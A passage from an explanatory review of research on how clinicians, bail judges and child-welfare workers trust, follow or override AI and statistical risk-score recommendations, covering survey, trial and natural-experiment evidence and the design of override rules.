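Clinicians often like these tools even when it is unclear how the tools affect decisions. In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 staff in two Danish emergency departments where an AI tool draws a red box around suspected fractures on X-rays. Of the staff surveyed, 48 were satisfied with the tool as a decision aid and 38 trusted it to detect fractures correctly.

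When the tool found a fracture, 54 of the 56 felt more confident in their assessment. When it found none, only 32 felt more confident in ruling one out, and 21 said they did not. Jul and colleagues were surprised, because developers usually design such tools to miss as few fractures as possible, even if that means more false alarms.

This design should make a negative result more reliable than a positive one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a fracture, and the tool marks 190 of them along with 120 of the 800 without one. Only 61% of the marked patients have a fracture, while 99% of the unmarked patients do not. Staff may still have good reason to feel surer about a positive result, because a red box shows them where to look, while a blank image gives them nothing to check.

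The survey didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether either kind of confidence was justified. The researchers also examined records from the hospital's review meetings, where specialists check the emergency department's X-rays and change patients' treatment if necessary. If the tool had prevented many mistakes, specialists should have made fewer changes, but the researchers found no significant difference in these changes between February 2023, before the tool arrived, and the same month in 2024 and 2025. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because nobody recorded which patients staff used the tool for. Its results also took about eight minutes to appear, and staff might already have decided by then.

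Other studies show a similar gap between doctors' opinions of AI and its effect on their accuracy. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, readers rated their satisfaction with help from GPT-4 at 4.0 and their trust at 3.6, but the improvement in their diagnoses was not statistically significant. Only 16% of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment thought the AI was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice, although its help didn't raise their average accuracy.

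Doctors can also become more confident without looking more closely at the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn attention to something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. If the AI agrees with a resident because both relied on the same feature, some of that extra confidence may come from counting the same evidence twice.

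### Whether expertise protects

The mammogram and aneurysm studies both suggest that experience gives some protection against wrong advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the advice was wrong, and did slightly better when it was right. They therefore probably had better answers of their own, and greater distrust of the AI seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. But there were only five radiologists in the most experienced group, and even they were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with bad advice. In RSNA's press release about the experiment, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch says it was surprising that the AI's advice harmed even highly experienced radiologists' performance.

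Resisting wrong advice is also different from benefiting from advice overall. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 made no clear difference for either senior physicians or those still in training. Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of their radiologists improved with AI. They cite work by Yu and colleagues in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve. They also cite research by Daniel Martin that found a better predictor, which is how well radiologists know their own accuracy. This fits the earlier evidence that self-confidence helps people use advice only if they are more confident when they are right.

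Job titles and years of service may be a poor basis for deciding which kind of AI help someone should receive. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, propose measuring how a system affects different users and then adapting it to their role, skill, confidence and tendency to rely on advice. They define influence as a system's capacity to change a user's decision or how the user feels about it, including their confidence.

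The researchers applied their measures to four studies with 330 clinicians, from trainees to specialists, who made more than 15,000 decisions about MRI scans, heart tracings, X-rays and endoscopy. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the highest score on the researchers' index of influence was only 0.27, in the X-ray study. In the MRI study, the main problem was that clinicians stuck to their first answers, which limited how much good advice could help them.

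A hospital that looked only at how often its MRI readers agreed with the AI could miss this problem. It might warn them against over-reliance when they needed help recognising good advice. However, the four studies involved different tasks and groups of clinicians, so the differences between them don't show that MRI readers are generally more stubborn than X-ray readers.

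## Judges and child-welfare workers who override risk scores

A hospital can often check a diagnosis against later tests, but courts and child-protection agencies have more trouble checking their decisions because each decision affects what they can find out. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. If a child-welfare worker closes a report without sending an investigator, harm to the child may stay hidden.

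### What the scores predict

Risk scores are statistical predictions based mainly on official records. A pretrial score predicts whether a defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. The judge usually sees the score with a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. An override is a decision to do the opposite of what the tool recommends.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in the Pennsylvania county that includes Pittsburgh. The tool scores each child in a household from 1 to 20 on the predicted risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. Hotline workers see the household's highest score and decide whether to send an investigator. Investigators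 don't see the score. The law requires an investigation of alleged abuse, so the tool mainly affects reports of neglect.

Most Allegheny scores come without a recommendation, so workers have nothing to override. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

### Judging decisions when some outcomes are missing

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

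The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) would have followed if the tool had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from leniency, because a judge who releases more people will tend to see more misconduct even if she ranks defendants exactly as the tool does.

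Judges detained some of the people the tool would have released, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They relied on the court's shift system, which assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. For example, among the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores, judges who released 80% might see misconduct in 15% of those released, and judges who released 90% might see it in 14.5%. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group. A judge who released 80% of all her defendants and saw misconduct in 16% of those released would have done two percentage points worse than the tool.

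An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool. This estimate relies on random assignment. Without it, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

These estimates are imprecise. The plausible range is about 41% to 97% for the 69% figure, and zero to about 22% for the share of judges who beat the tool, estimated at 10%. But the differences between judges were not just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half.

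### What marked the better judges

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict performance. Judges who had been police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but this could be due to chance because the researchers tested several characteristics.

Both groups also used the facts behind the score in much the same way. They differed in how they used private information (facts that the judge has and the tool lacks). The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more lenient than the better judges towards defendants charged with violence against an adult, and towards those whose reports listed an aggravating factor such as a threat to the community, even though those facts did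 predict misconduct.

Weaker judges also reacted to events that had almost no bearing on the defendant before them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed after such a case.

The review *Man and machine* (2026) calls the evidence about private information suggestive, because the study included only 62 judges. Another reason for caution is that the better judges more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol, and less often set cash bail. If supervision or treatment changed how defendants behaved, some of these judges' advantage came from what they ordered rather than from better predictions.

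### Aims the score doesn't measure

One objection is that judges have aims other than preventing misconduct. A judge may correctly predict that a defendant is high-risk but release him because he is the only parent at home. This comparison would still count that decision against the judge.

Angelova and colleagues point out that bail judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge with other aims is still falling short of her legal task. They also tested several aims that might explain the results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, to allow for judges who care more about violent crime than missed court dates, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities, which counts against the explanation that judges accept more misconduct in return for equal treatment by race. When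 the researchers looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in each group.

These tests make it unlikely that a preference for one of those groups explains the result. They can't rule out aims that vary from case to case, such as concern for a defendant's children. The legal answer also doesn't apply to sentencing, where the law allows judges to pursue several aims. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a tool in Virginia would have lengthened young people's sentences if followed, but judges systematically departed from its recommendations. A judge may consider youth a reason for leniency even if young people are more likely to reoffend.

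### Randomised trials of a pretrial score

Dozens of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see its scores and recommendation. Kosuke Imai and colleagues published the first analysis, based on preliminary data, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). They found little overall effect on the judge's decisions, and their results suggested that the recommendations might be harsher than necessary.

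Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, later analysed 1,891 cases from the same trial. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have committed no misconduct without it, and release without cash bail as a mistake if the defendant then committed misconduct.

Nobody can directly observe whether a defendant given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it, but researchers can tell whether this mistake became more or less common by randomly assigning which cases come with risk scores. Suppose a judge releases 750 of the 1,000 defendants in each of two groups without cash bail. Of those released, 600 stay out of trouble in the group without scores and 610 in the group with them. Because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so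 the scores must have spared about 10 such people from needless cash bail.

In the real trial, seeing the tool's output did not detectably change the judge's error rate. If the judge had followed every recommendation, she or he would have imposed needless cash bail more often than when deciding alone.

This result is compatible with the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which most judges would have done better by deferring to the tool, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues tested how well a tool ranked defendants, at whatever release rate the judge preferred, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a tool's actual recommendations, including its cutoff for cash bail. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them.

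*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial of the same tool, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there decided from paper files without a hearing. The table shows the share of all cases in which judges' decisions differed from the tool's recommendations.

| Trial | Judge more lenient than the tool | Judge harsher than the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, recommendation hidden | 20.7% | 9.4% |
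| Dane County, recommendation shown | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| Utah, recommendation hidden | 5.0% | 52.7% |
| Utah, recommendation shown | 5.6% | 46.1% |

In both places, showing the recommendation reduced disagreement by only about 6 percentage points. Most of the disagreement came from judges and the tool having different standards, with judges stricter than the tool in one place and more lenient in the other. Each jurisdiction sets its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation, so the tool's standard may also have differed between the two.

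Imai and colleagues identify another good reason to depart from a high score. The score predicts what will happen if the defendant is released without cash bail, but not whether cash bail would help. Cash bail may prevent a crime by one defendant, make no difference to a second and make a third more likely to offend. A judge who thinks it would be useless or harmful can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation.

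### A fault that showed workers the wrong score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines Allegheny's tool during its first 17 months, when a technical fault corrupted some scores. Database queries sometimes returned zero for information the county had on record about a family. The tool then calculated a score from the wrong values and displayed it as usual.

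The fault created a natural experiment because it accidentally varied something that researchers could not ethically vary themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the score that each family should have received, so they could compare reports where workers saw the same score but the correct scores differed. If workers had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated these reports at the same rate.

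When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, child-welfare workers sent an investigator in almost 60% of cases where the score was too low, and in about 30% of the other cases. Investigators, who did not see the scores, then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers' extra concern seems to have been justified.

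Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They treated these much like correct scores, except at the top of the scale, where the tool marked reports for mandatory investigation. They investigated 66% of all marked reports and 57% of those marked by mistake, so they overrode the mistaken ones more often but still followed the tool on most of them.

Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but their choices moved closer to its scores. Among reports whose correct score was high enough for mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

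The study also does not show that workers noticed the fault. They had the details of the call and could open the county's records, which still correctly showed the facts that the tool had read as zero. They may have judged the family from this information and given the score limited weight. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so later recruits might not do as well.

Workers saw the score without any reasons for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that listing the facts behind each score might have revealed the zeros, but could also have led workers to think they didn't need to open the records.

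The comparison is limited because a "correct" score is only what the model would have calculated from the right data, which doesn't establish whether the child was in danger. Some recalculated scores also included facts that the county learned after the call, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the zeros.

### Racial disparities in Allegheny

According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), earlier research found that the Allegheny tool's predicted decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points overall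 and by 6.0 points among reports with the highest scores, where investigation was usually the default.

The two findings are compatible, because workers with the tool could produce smaller disparities than both the tool alone and workers without it.

The quality of decisions seems to have improved as well. Of the reports that workers closed without an investigation, a smaller share led to a child's removal from home within six months. Rittenhouse and colleagues put the drop at 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. But the overall racial gap in investigations partly returned in later years, and other changes in the county might explain some of the results. Two of the three researchers also built the tool and have interests in a data consultancy.

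Stronger evidence comes from *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another child-protection agency that randomised workers' access to a risk score. Access reduced harm to children and seems to have reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, though only a small share of the children in that setting were Black.

A score may be unfair to a particular family even when the gap is smaller. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) argues that some of the Allegheny tool's predictors mark families permanently and leave them no recourse. A worker who knows a family's circumstances have changed may have good reason to discount such a score.

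### Information, feedback and blame

Allegheny workers and bail judges both had private information, so access to it can't explain why the workers caught many errors while most of the judges did worse than their tool. The kind of information may matter more. The workers could read the true values of facts the tool had got wrong, while the judges had to estimate how much an extra fact, such as a missing telephone number, should change a prediction. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

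The comparison is also uneven because De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for workers overriding faulty scores, whereas Angelova and colleagues tested judges against a tool that was working normally. Allegheny workers might also have done worse than their tool on the reports it scored correctly.

Better feedback is an unlikely explanation, because neither group received much. Allegheny workers learned what happened to a family only in rare cases, such as a child's death. In the bail study, when a released defendant was arrested again, a different judge usually heard the new case. Even full records could show judges only their mistaken releases, not their needless detentions.

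This imbalance also affects who gets blamed. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Public scrutiny made them more compliant, but misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice.

A recommendation can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. An earlier draft by Albright suggests this is because judges are less liable for a mistake if the tool recommended the decision.

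### Override rates and override rules

A low override rate may mean that a tool is good, that staff don't check it, or that they fear blame. The better and weaker bail judges overrode the tool at similar rates, so nobody could have told them apart by override rate alone.

*Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the detention tool used by US immigration officers stopped recommending release in June 2017. The tool then recommended detention in many more cases, but officers became only slightly more likely to override those recommendations. If they had been judging each case independently, the override rate should have risen sharply. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release, so a second reviewer can block good overrides as well as bad ones.

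The Allegheny rule has a similar risk, because it makes rejecting a high score harder whether or not the score is right. It also applies only to high scores, so workers need no approval to investigate a family with a low score. Such a rule makes sense if missing a child in danger is much worse than an unnecessary investigation, but it will produce more unnecessary investigations.

An agency could instead require staff to record a reason for each override. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data and unusual facts about the case as two good reasons. The agency could then correct faulty records and check whether the facts staff cite predict outcomes. None of these studies tested such a rule, and the extra work might discourage justified overrides. The rule also wouldn't reveal wrong recommendations that staff accepted. To find those, the agency would have to review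 a random sample of the cases in which staff and the tool agreed.
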